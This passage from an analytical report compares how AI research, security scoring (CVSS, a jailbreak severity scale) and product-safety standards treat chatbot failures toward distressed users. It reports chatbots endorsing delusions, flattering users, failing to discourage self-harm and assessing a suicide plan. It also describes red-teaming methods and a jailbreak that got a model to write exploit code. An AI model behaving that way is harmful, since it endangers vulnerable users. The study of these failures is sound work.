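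The judge scored each exchange without seeing what had come before, so the rise means that the replies got worse rather than that earlier exchanges led the judge to rate similar replies more harshly. But this scoring could miss a conversation like Dana's, in which every exchange looks fine by itself. The researchers also scored whole conversations, partly to address such cases.

The researchers also tested whether one bad reply leads to others. In about 500 conversations, they found the first reply that scored at least 7 on the ten-point scale, replaced it with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were safer than in an unchanged copy of the conversation, and the difference lasted for all five turns the researchers followed. The effect was small, at about 0.4 points, but this is some of the best evidence that replies build on one another, because the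 two copies differed only in that reply at the point where they split. The user's messages also affected the replies. In a separate test, the researchers softened the message just before the bad reply, and the chatbot's answer to it improved.

To check the automated scores, 27 doctors rated a sample of the exchanges. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the judge's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Pairs of doctors agreed slightly less, at 0.41, so the judge did about as well as another doctor would have. This is weak support for the judge, because the doctors agreed only moderately and few were likely to be specialists. None of the ten who named a field was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist on the research team, who scored whole conversations, agreed with the judge more closely (0.73 on a related measure). Because raters disagreed this much, averages over hundreds of conversations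 are more reliable than the score of any single reply.

In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a different sort of user. Many of these users had done something wrong, or were thinking about it, and did not want to be told it was wrong. The researchers based the personas on 298 existing dialogues, with subjects ranging from serious crimes to harmless small talk. They led each user through five stages, from mild confusion through blame and open challenge to a weary refusal to change.

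The five chatbots tested were all fairly old, and GPT-4o did best. A model acting as judge gave it an average of 8.4 out of 10 for respectful tone but only 7.2 for ethical guidance. Typical failures included repeating the same refusal, overlooking the user's rising anger, and offering a line of sympathy followed by a stock moral, and they became more likely as the user grew more emotional. One comparison suggests that sycophancy is hard to remove because making a chatbot warmer may make it a little less willing to disagree. A version of Llama 3 further trained for emotional support scored slightly higher than the original for empathy (6.8 against 6.5) but slightly lower for ethical guidance (6.4 against 6.6).

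This study is weaker evidence about accumulating harm than the audit of nine chatbots. The users always became more provocative in later turns, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from longer conversations and how much from more difficult users. The judge's scores for ethical guidance also correlated only weakly with human raters' scores (0.34). A clumsy or preachy reply is a failure, but it may not hurt anyone.

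Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish attacks such as jailbreaks from harm that arises when a model with its safety training intact talks to a person in distress. Waiting for such harm to develop could take months, so they built models that would cause it. They altered the internal activity of three small models that anyone can download, while the models generated text, to strengthen traits such as romanticising loss or giving emotional validation without guidance. They then gave the altered models messages from a mental health dataset, one sentence at a time, in more than 110 conversations of 20 turns.

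The altered version of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 2.3 on a five-point scale where 5 is a fully appropriate response, compared with 4.1 for the original. The altered models got significantly worse after the second turn. Chia and colleagues then gave them AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful prompts. The altered Llama produced unsafe content for 0.2% of them, compared with 5.4% for the original. The rate rose for the largest model they tested, but only from 0.4% to 1.4%.

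A model can therefore refuse almost every request in a security test and still respond terribly to someone in crisis. This matters to anyone who relies on jailbreak tests to judge whether a chatbot is safe. The experiment doesn't show how often commercial chatbots behave like this, because the researchers made these models harmful on purpose. Some of the altered models also became rather incoherent, and no human raters checked the scores. The original models stayed steady over all 20 turns, so a conversation of that length does not necessarily weaken a model's responses.

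### Longer conversations and newer models

Twenty sentences is short compared with Viktoria's six hours a day. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) studied much longer conversations, using transcripts from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm after talking to chatbots. They took extracts of up to 20 messages, gave a newer model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages, and had it write the next reply. Another model checked the reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic feelings or discouraging self-harm.

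When the team put 350 earlier messages from the same conversation before an extract, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The model may have been copying bad replies in the longer history. After allowing for this, Moore and colleagues still found that an extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about the same amount. Sycophancy did not clearly change, so it and weakening safeguards may be partly separate problems, and fixing one may not fix the other.

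The study also shows fairly clear progress at OpenAI. GPT-4o gave delusional replies 50.3% of the time, while GPT-5.4 did so 15.6% of the time. Replies that facilitated harm fell from 6.7% to below 1%. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both did worse on delusions than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and every model tested still showed some of the behaviours.

OpenAI's own figures also show large improvements. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes an update to GPT-5 prepared with more than 170 clinicians. In difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards rose from 77% to 91%. For psychosis, mania and similar problems, it rose from 27% to 92%. The company also estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. Clinicians who rated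 the same replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a good reply is partly a matter of opinion.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced further changes for risks that emerge gradually. ChatGPT can now draw on "safety summaries", short notes about worrying things a user said in earlier chats, which it keeps for a limited time. OpenAI reported that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. It did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which would leave 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10% unsafe.

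Independent tests of 2026 models show less uniform results. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of high-risk mental health conversations, leading models were supportive and assessed several kinds of risk consistently, while weaker ones persistently failed to explore the risk. Most of the benchmark's conversations are about the danger itself, as they might be with a counsellor, but people often reveal distress in passing while asking about something else.

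Peart and colleagues tested that situation in June and July 2026. With three community mental health support workers in London, they wrote a chat in which a young person asks for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg. They added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, each short of a crisis. The signs of depression included poor sleep, loss of appetite and withdrawal from friends. All five signs appeared in the twenty-first message in one version, while in the other they were spread out, one about every five messages, ending with the twenty-first. The support workers had decided how strongly a chatbot should respond, and a model judged whether the reply to that final message met their standard.

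| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least suggested support, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

All six models responded more weakly when the signs were spread out, although the support workers' expectations hardly changed. GPT-5.5's result is the most striking because OpenAI had spent at least a year on this kind of problem before releasing it. The standard behind its 3% was demanding, so the figure should not be read as a 97% failure rate. In eight of the nine scenarios the support workers wanted more than a gentle suggestion of support, and GPT-5.5 made at least such a suggestion in 71% of the conversations. The study also scored only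 the final reply, so a model that had recommended a doctor ten messages earlier got no credit for it. Failing to mention someone's poor sleep is also much less serious than helping to write a farewell note.

The results do not contradict OpenAI's. OpenAI's May changes concerned suicide, self-harm and harm to others, while Peart and colleagues deliberately used signs that fell short of an emergency. They also queried the models directly, without the instructions, filters and memory that a product such as ChatGPT adds.

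Failure rates have therefore fallen substantially where the danger is explicit, which is consistent with Transluce's finding that leading models have become far less likely to encourage suicide. When distress emerged gradually, the better models of mid-2026 did well, but the others often missed it. The large gap between the two Claude models and the rest suggests that the problem can be at least partly solved. Peart and colleagues note that, under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should volunteer information a user would want and protect the user's interests. This might explain the difference, but they cannot tell from their data whether it does.

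### Simulated patients and real ones

A sceptic could say that a simulated patient is a kind of attacker. Weilnhammer and colleagues told theirs to plan messages that fit the patient's profile and were likely to cause a safety failure, and they call their method automated adversarial red teaming. Deng and colleagues describe their simulated users as "adversarial yet psychologically coherent". OpenAI likewise chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, and warned that the error rates did not represent average use. A person in despair does not plan messages to cause a failure, so if these tests find only what a determined adversary can produce, they belong with the evidence about jailbreaks.

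The sceptic is right that the scores from these studies don't measure the share of real conversations that go wrong. A partner that keeps pushing until the model fails will find more failures than a typical user, and the experiment with softened messages shows that pressure from the user makes replies worse.

But the tests can still show that ordinary users can reach these failures. A chatbot responds only to the text, so a real person who sent the same messages would get much the same replies, whatever her motives. The question is whether real people write such messages. Weilnhammer and colleagues barred their simulated users from asking directly for step-by-step instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. The doctors who rated the exchanges judged 80% of the simulated messages to be broadly plausible or to read as genuine, and 1% to be clearly artificial. But they saw the exchanges one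 at a time, and a conversation of ten believable messages may still be unusual as a whole.

The two studies without an adversarial user face less of this difficulty. In the pasta conversation, the user follows a fixed script and cannot react to what the chatbot writes, so there is no pressure. The messages in *DelusionEval* came from real people. Neither study measures how often harm occurs in ordinary use, since Moore and colleagues selected extracts that showed harmful behaviour and Peart and colleagues planted the signs of distress. Replaying a transcript also gives the new model a history that another chatbot helped to create, and the conversation might never have gone that far with the new model.

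Artificial tests can also make chatbots look safer than they are. Most of these test conversations lasted ten or twenty turns, while real ones can continue for weeks and draw on a product's memory of earlier chats. When Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o on their extracts, its rate of delusional replies was far below the 86.2% in the original transcripts, most of which came from GPT-4o. They expected a large gap because they had picked the extracts for their harmful replies, but they think missing memory and product instructions may explain some of it.

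OpenAI has said that it is adding tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. It also has the real conversations, which no outside researcher has. OpenAI estimated that its 2025 update cut the rate of substandard replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. It must have had some estimate of the rate before and after the update to calculate this, but it published only the reduction.

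## How security scores treat easy and difficult attacks

A company that knows how often its chatbot fails still has to decide which failures to fix first, and security teams have long used severity scores to help with such decisions. The published scoring rules mostly don't rank an attack higher for being difficult. This is evidence against one possible reason that ordinary-use failures might rank low, which is that security people are impressed by clever attacks and so rank a jailbreak that took an expert weeks above a bad reply that any teenager could get.

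The usual score for software vulnerabilities is CVSS, which the US non-profit FIRST owns and publishes. According to FIRST's *User Guide* (2019), the payment card industry's security standard requires merchants who process card payments to show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more.

FIRST released the current version, 4.0, in November 2023. Version 3.1, from 2019, is better for seeing how difficulty affects the score, because anyone can calculate it by hand.

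### One vulnerability scored twice

In version 3.1, an analyst describes a vulnerability by choosing from short lists of options. Four choices cover how easy it is to exploit: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what kind of account the attacker needs, and whether another person has to do something, such as install a program. Three cover the damage to confidentiality (whether the attacker can read private data), integrity (whether they can alter data) and availability (whether they can stop the system working). The last, scope, covers whether the damage spreads to a system under separate control.

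Each option has a fixed number. If the damage does not spread, FIRST combines the numbers as follows:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

base score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

If the impact is zero, the base score is zero, however easy the attack.

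Suppose a flaw lets anyone on the internet take complete control of a server, without an account or anybody's help. Each of the three kinds of damage is rated "high", which has a value of 0.56, so the impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87. The exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The two add up to 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8, a "critical" score.

Now suppose the attack works only under conditions the attacker can't control, so the attacker has to prepare and may not succeed at will. Attack complexity changes from low to high, and its value falls from 0.77 to 0.44. Exploitability drops to 2.22 and the total to 8.09, which rounds up to 8.1, or "high". The harder attack scores 1.7 points less, although it does the same damage.

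Other obstacles also lower the score. In every row of this table, the attacker ends up with complete control of the server.

| What the attack requires | Exploitability | Base score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only an internet connection | 3.89 | 9.8 | Critical |
| Some action by another person | 2.84 | 8.8 | High |
| Conditions outside the attacker's control | 2.22 | 8.1 | High |
| An administrator's account | 1.23 | 7.2 | High |
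| Physical access to the machine | 0.91 | 6.8 | Medium |
| All four obstacles together | 0.12 | 6.0 | Medium |

FIRST reasons that more people can reach a flaw over the internet than can touch the machine, so the remote flaw gets the higher score. Publishing easy-to-use attack code also increases the number of possible attackers, because unskilled people can use it, and an optional adjustment to the score accounts for this. If no such code exists, the 9.8 in the first row falls to 9.0.

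The equations also give the top score only to the easiest attacks. A vulnerability can reach 10 only if the attacker needs no special conditions, no account, no physical or local access and no help from a victim, and if the damage spreads to another system. Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, became public in December 2021 and scored 10. It would have scored lower if it had been harder to exploit. *Log4shell*, a paper on its consequences for web security, calls it one of the most significant vulnerabilities of the modern age.

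The suspicion that security scores overrate exotic attacks has some basis, because the scores discount difficulty only slightly. Exploitability falls by a factor of 32 between the first and last rows of the table, but the score falls only from 9.8 to 6.0. The equation adds exploitability to impact, whereas expected harm is the chance of failure multiplied by the harm. So an almost unusable attack that does total damage scores higher than an attack that anyone could carry out but that exposes only a little restricted data, which gets 5.3. This favours attacks with grave consequences, not clever attacks as such. The values also aren't probabilities. FIRST's committee sorted real vulnerabilities into severity groups, then worked with Deloitte to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced those groups.

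The difficulty of finding a flaw doesn't affect its CVSS score. Analysts assume that the attacker has already found it, so a flaw that took a year of research to find gets the same score as one somebody noticed by accident, if both are equally easy to exploit afterwards. If security researchers admire difficulty, much of their admiration is probably for finding the flaw, which CVSS doesn't measure.

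Version 4.0 also gives difficult attacks lower scores. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) calls this reduction a "penalty". The old version applied the same penalty whether an attacker had to defeat a security mechanism or only had to keep trying until the timing was right. FIRST was dissatisfied with this and split the metric in two, so "attack complexity" now covers only the effort of getting past defences. In an example from FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, a flaw's score falls from 9.3 to 8.7 when the system is behind a firewall, and to 7.7 when a device that blocks known attacks also makes the flaw harder to exploit.

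By the same reasoning, a chatbot failure that requires a jailbreak would rank below an identical failure that doesn't, because a jailbreak is a way of getting past a defence. Another change in version 4.0 is even closer to Microsoft's view that a benign user's case is "probably worse". When an attack depends on something the victim does, analysts now record whether the victim's part was "passive" or "active", and the passive case counts as more severe. A passive victim might open a web page that an attacker has altered, while an active one takes a specific, conscious step, such as dismissing a security warning. Security scoring therefore already includes a version of the tie-breaker that ranks failures in ordinary use higher when the harm would be equal.

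### Scoring a harmful conversation

CVSS produces a strange result for a conversation like Viktoria's, in which ChatGPT assessed her plan for suicide, because an analyst has to treat Viktoria as the attacker. Her "attack" would get 3.89 for exploitability, the maximum score for ease of attack, because she reached ChatGPT over the internet, needed no special conditions and relied on nobody else. She may have needed an account, but FIRST generally doesn't count accounts that people can create for themselves as an obstacle.

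But nobody read private data or altered any data, and ChatGPT kept working. The scores for confidentiality, integrity and availability impact are all zero, so the overall impact is 6.42 × (1 − 1 × 1 × 1) = 0. An impact of zero makes the whole score zero. *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from NIST, the US government's standards institute, includes the same rule. Without it, the conversation would score 3.9, which is still "low".

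FIRST explains in version 4.0 that a system loses integrity when an attacker changes its data without authorisation, and nobody had tampered with ChatGPT. An analyst might still count the reply as a low loss of integrity, since FIRST also says that integrity concerns the "trustworthiness and veracity of information", and a chatbot that encourages a suicidal person is not trustworthy. The conversation would then score 5.3 under version 3.1, the same as a flaw that lets a stranger make minor changes to a shop's website, and that score would not reflect the danger to Viktoria.

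FIRST defines an attacker as a person who tries to evade security services and violate a system's security policy, and a vulnerability as a weakness whose exploitation harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. By these definitions, Viktoria was not an attacker and the chatbot's behaviour was not a vulnerability. FIRST also advises analysts to treat the effect on users as secondary when a flaw crashes a web server, because "users are not considered components". The conversation scores zero because it falls outside what CVSS measures, not because FIRST considers it harmless.

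Many jailbreaks would also score zero under CVSS. If someone tricks a model into writing a scam or explaining how to make a poison, the model's data remain private and unaltered and the service stays up. The harm comes later, when a person uses the text. FIRST tells analysts to score the outcome "most directly and predictably associated with the attack", which makes it hard to count a crime that someone might later commit. CVSS therefore can't explain why a company would rank jailbreaks above ordinary-use failures, because both usually score zero.

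CVSS works better for AI failures that resemble ordinary security breaches. If a trick made a customer-service chatbot reveal every other customer's records, for example, the loss of confidentiality alone could bring the score to 7.5. Intigriti, which runs bug bounties for other companies, makes a similar distinction in *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*. It considers CVSS the right tool for many AI security findings but thinks AI safety needs an approach tailored to each customer.

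### Human safety in version 4.0

Version 4.0 does include human safety, in two places, and only one of them can change the score.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) lets a product's maker add optional "supplemental" labels, including one that marks the safety consequences of a vulnerability as "present" or "negligible". It uses the categories of IEC 61508, an international safety standard, in which minor injuries are negligible, major injuries are "marginal", the loss of one life is "critical", and the loss of several is "catastrophic". Anything from marginal upwards counts as present. The label does not affect the score, and FIRST warns that a missing label does not mean there is no danger.

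Safety also appears among the "environmental" metrics, which do affect the score and which an organisation that uses the product can set to reflect its own circumstances. Only an organisation that selects "Safety" can give damage to other systems the most severe level. A hospital, for instance, could do this to raise the score of a flaw that lets an attacker stop its infusion pumps. Version 3.1 calculated scores with a simple equation. For version 4.0, FIRST instead sorted about 15 million possible combinations of metrics into 270 groups, asked experts which groups were more severe, and ranked the groups with the method that chess federations use to rate players.

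A suicide would be grave enough for the Safety setting, since the loss of a single life counts as critical. But FIRST allows that setting only when exploiting a "technical vulnerability" affects the system's integrity or availability and could predictably injure someone. The North Carolina school whose pupil discussed suicide with Gemini could not use it for a bad reply from a chatbot that was working normally. SecurityWeek reports that FIRST said it added the safety values to make CVSS more applicable to industrial equipment and connected devices. The requirement makes sense for such equipment, because a flaw there hurts people through what the machine does, but a chatbot can hurt someone without malfunctioning in any way a security engineer would recognise.

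Makers generally publish only a base score and leave the environmental metrics to their customers. A hospital may have a security team that can score these, but Viktoria was using ChatGPT directly, with no organisation in between to judge the risk to her.

FIRST lets others write extensions to CVSS for fields such as safety and healthcare. An extension can change the final score if it leaves the existing formulas unchanged and keeps the result between 0 and 10. Somebody could write one for harm to chatbot users, but it would have to adjust an existing CVSS score, which in these cases would be zero. All of the severity would then come from the extension, so a separate scale would probably be simpler.

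### Severity and risk

FIRST says the base score measures severity, not risk. It stressed this in 2019 because of concerns that organisations were using the base score when they needed a full risk assessment. FIRST recommends supplementing the score with information about current threats and the particular system, and says a proper assessment usually also considers factors outside CVSS, such as exposure.

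FIRST excludes from CVSS several things that are central to comparing chatbot failures with jailbreaks, such as the number of customers affected and whether a flaw threatens life. CVSS therefore leaves out exposure, one of the three factors in expected harm. It reflects the chance of failure only indirectly, through how easy the attack is, and it covers only technical harm unless a customer uses the Safety setting.

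The base score is also deliberately pessimistic. Unless someone supplies better information, the calculation assumes that attackers have a working method, although only 3% to 5% of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities have known exploits, according to FIRST. Organisations can lower a score if they find no sign of attacks. If CVSS covered harmful AI replies, this adjustment would not lower the score of a reply found in a real person's transcript, because the failure has already happened.

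This matters most to organisations that rely on CVSS scores. A merchant must deal with a vulnerability that scores 5.3 or fail the card industry's test, while a failure that scores zero creates no such pressure. Companies can use other measures for problems that CVSS misses, as OpenAI does when it tests how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, also have their own rules about what counts.

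### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic proposed its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale after a jailbreak led it to suspend customers' access to its models. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Amazon researchers allegedly bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's new model, and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access worldwide.

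After making Fable 5 available again, Anthropic published an early draft of the scale it was developing with partner organisations. It said that there was no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, and that a shared scale would help developers and governments discuss the risk consistently. The episode shows that a jailbreak can prompt a very urgent official response. But the government was worried about national security, and nothing in Resilient Cyber's account suggests that it was reacting to how ingenious the technique was.

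An assessor adds up a jailbreak's scores on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain, or uplift | The attacker gets nothing beyond existing tools | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if they misuse it |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
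| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into a working attack takes a lot of effort and skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is already public, or very easy to find |

The total places the jailbreak in one of five bands, from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("critical"). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the result but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, if the developer can't fix the problem soon or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another.

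Two of the four axes therefore give more points to easier jailbreaks. If two jailbreaks unlock the same abilities, one that anybody can copy from a public website scores higher than one that a specialist spent months finding and reported privately. The scale goes further than CVSS, which ignores the effort needed to find a flaw.

On the first axis, output that helps experts scores higher than output that helps only novices. This axis measures what the model produces rather than how clever the jailbreak is. Anthropic separates skill in cyberattacks from skill in using language models, so a simple prompt that took almost no skill with language models would still score very highly if it unlocked expert hacking.

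If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic illustrates this with three examples in which someone jailbreaks a model into finding the Log4Shell vulnerability. Two are set in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could have found the flaw, and the jailbreak is rated more severe. The third is set today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the attacker gains nothing and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

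Log4Shell still has a CVSS base score of 10, because that score describes the flaw and does not change with time. Anthropic's scale measures what the jailbroken model adds to the attacker's other tools. Its filters for Fable 5 are similarly meant to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. Anthropic sees a benefit in letting it find the rest, since defenders need to find and fix them. This is a sensible way to judge misuse, because blocking one model does little good if an attacker can use another.

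The same rule would give Adam Raine's conversations a zero, because the replies gave nobody any new ability to attack a computer. An assessor would therefore never score ease or discoverability, although both would be close to their maximum if his parents' account is right. Comparing the replies with a search engine instead of with hacking tools would not help much, since the advice not to open up to his mother would still show no uplift.

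The scale would also miss many jailbreaks. Anthropic leaves fraud and scams that don't involve malware to other safeguards, so the scammer in Microsoft's case study would probably get no rating. Mozilla's 0DIN programme covers more subjects. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 based on how many developers and models a jailbreak affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous its output is, with no points for difficulty.

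Harmful conversations have their own scales, such as the ten-point one that Weilnhammer and colleagues used, but a 7 on that scale can't be compared with a 7 on CVSS or a CJS-3. A company can't use these scores to choose between fixing a serious cyber jailbreak and fixing a chatbot that sometimes discourages people in distress from confiding in their families. It needs to estimate how many people each failure is likely to hurt, and how badly.

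### Prestige and difficulty

The formal scores leave out the harm done to a distressed user; they don't lower it for being easy to cause. Security researchers could still value difficulty informally, through contests, conference talks and publications. There is reason to expect this, because experts learn little from a flaw that anyone could have found, and defeating a strong defence is a good way to demonstrate skill.

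Log4Shell, by contrast, became one of the best-known flaws in the field even though it was as easy to exploit as the CVSS scale can record. *Log4shell* gives the flaw's top CVSS score as one of the reasons for its importance. But this is a single case, and a flaw that affects so many systems would have become famous however much skill it took to exploit, so it is weak evidence of what researchers admire when the stakes are lower.

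Whether prestige favours difficult attacks is therefore an open question. A fair test would compare flaws that do similar damage but differ in how hard they are to find or exploit, and check which ones win prizes or are presented at leading conferences. Prize money alone could mislead. A contest might pay more for an attack on a well-defended phone because many people depend on the phone and working attacks are scarce, even if the judges don't value elegance.

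The answer would also matter less for ordinary-use failures than it might seem. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that most AI safety research assumes adversarial intent. That assumption covers one-line jailbreaks as well as elaborate ones but excludes Viktoria's conversations, so researchers who stopped admiring difficult attacks could still overlook people like her.

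## How product safety treats foreseeable use

Security scores start with an attacker, so they fit Viktoria's conversations poorly. Safety engineers for cars and medical devices start with normal use, and courts do much the same when they decide whether a manufacturer owes an injured person money. Both also consider mistakes and some deliberate misuse, if the manufacturer could have predicted them.

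### A steering fault at two speeds

ISO 26262 is a car-safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers imagine a fault in a particular driving situation and rate three things:

- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries)
- exposure, from E0 to E4, which is how often drivers are in that situation
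- controllability, from C0 to C3, which is how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid the harm

A fixed table converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. Level D calls for the strictest precautions, and a hazard below level A needs only ordinary quality management (QM). *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives an airbag that goes off by itself as an example of level D and a brake light failure as an example of level B.

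The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, applied the table to "steer-by-wire" cars, in which electronics replace the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. In one hazard, the car swerves on a country road and hits another vehicle head-on. NHTSA rated this S3 because the crash could be fatal, and C3 because the driver could do little about it. At 100 to 130 km/h, exposure is E4 because people may well spend more than 10% of their driving time this way, so the hazard is level D. Above 130 km/h, exposure falls to E3 and the hazard to level C. The faster crash would probably be worse, but it gets a lower level because people seldom drive that fast. A still rarer situation would be level B if rated E2, or level A if rated E1.

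*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes a shortcut that adds the three numbers. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. The swerve scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 at the lower speed and 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 at the higher one.

Addition works better here than in CVSS because the exposure classes rise in roughly tenfold steps, so adding a point for each step has much the same effect as multiplying. In ISO's guidance, E2 means less than 1% of driving time, E3 means 1% to 10%, and E4 means more than 10%. The ASIL leaves out the chance that the fault occurs, because it sets how hard engineers must work to keep that chance low. It also leaves out the number of cars on the road, so the swerve gets the same level whether the model sells a thousand cars or a million.

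The ratings require judgement. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 assessments from industrial car projects and had two safety engineers review each one independently. The engineers agreed about 90% of the time, more often than the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI. This comparison slightly overstates the engineers' consistency, because they were checking existing ratings rather than rating from scratch.

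ISO 26262 mainly covers malfunctions, but a chatbot that agrees with a user's delusion may be working as its developer built it. The car industry has a separate standard for a similar problem, ISO 21448. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) explain in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that it deals with hazards from "correct but inadequate function", such as a self-driving system that makes a dangerous decision although nothing in it has broken. Car engineers can therefore treat a bad decision as a safety problem without finding a fault or an attacker.

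### Separate ratings for attacks

Carmakers use another standard, ISO/SAE 21434, for deliberate attacks. Engineers identify what an attacker could target and what harm could follow, then trace the paths an attack might take. They rate the impact from negligible to severe and the feasibility of each path from very low to high. Together, the ratings give a risk value from 1 to 5. In a worked example from *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020), a threat with a major safety impact and high feasibility gets a 4, and one with a moderate impact and medium feasibility gets a 2.

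Manufacturers can choose how to rate feasibility. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) lists three methods that the standard offers as examples. One adds up scores for the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker needs. Another uses the exploitability metrics from CVSS. The simplest is based only on whether the attacker can act remotely or must be near the car. If several paths lead to the same harm, engineers can use the rating of the easiest one, which makes sense because an attacker would probably choose it.

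According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), engineers use the same measure of injury for faults and attacks, since they derive the safety impact of an attack from ISO 26262. But they rate a fault by how often the dangerous situation arises, and an attack by how feasible it is. This makes sense because a random steering fault causes a high-speed crash only if it occurs at high speed, so people are safer when that situation is rare. Rarity offers less protection against an attacker, who can wait until the car is going fast.

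AI companies could copy this arrangement, which would give a harmful reply to a distressed user its own rating instead of a zero on a scale for attacks. But the two standards give no way to compare an ASIL of C with a risk value of 4, so a company would still need another way to decide which problem to fix first.

### Misuse that a manufacturer can predict

OpenAI attributes the harm in Raine partly to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. A medical device manufacturer could not dismiss a problem just by calling it misuse. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to record reasonably foreseeable misuse and include it in their risk analysis, along with the intended use. It defines such misuse as use that the manufacturer did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour" (ISO, 2019). The misuse can be intentional or unintentional.

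The Johner Institute, which writes guidance for device manufacturers, gives the example of a patient who shares a lancet for drawing blood with relatives, although the instructions say to use it once. The manufacturer has to plan for that, but not for a surgeon who uses a disposable general-surgery scalpel for experimental surgery on nerves. There is no clear boundary between these extremes, but the institute suggests that anything that has already happened once counts as foreseeable.

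Whether a product is a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer intends, so ChatGPT does not become one merely because people talk to it about their health. But ISO says manufacturers of other products can use the same process. If OpenAI did, it would probably have to treat a teenager's giving a false reason for asking about suicide as foreseeable misuse. It would be especially hard to deny that this was foreseeable if ChatGPT suggested the false reason, as Adam's parents allege.

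The same definition covers many jailbreaks, though. Once people are sharing a jailbreak online, the developer can readily predict that others will use it, and the definition applies even if they do so on purpose. ISO 14971 therefore gives companies a reason to take both kinds of failure seriously, but not to rank failures in ordinary use first.

A related standard on the usability of medical devices, IEC 62366-1, excludes some deliberate acts as "abnormal use". An act qualifies only if the user knowingly violates normal use and the manufacturer could not reasonably control the risk through the device's interface. The Johner Institute gives the example of a hospital technician who switches off a ventilator's safety alarms because they are distracting. By analogy, a jailbreak that takes one sentence would be hard to class as abnormal, because the developer could probably guard against it. A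 jailbreak that defeats every known defence might qualify, although it could be far more dangerous. This exclusion is useful for deciding what a manufacturer should have done, but it would be a bad way to rank harm.

### Foreseeable use in court

American courts mostly use two tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a court weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits and often asks whether the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative.

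California, where many of the ChatGPT suits are pending, lets plaintiffs use either test. Its supreme court set out this approach in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a man hurt while operating a loader on sloping ground. The court held that jurors should consider reasonably foreseeable use as well as the use the manufacturer intended. It also held that once a plaintiff shows the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

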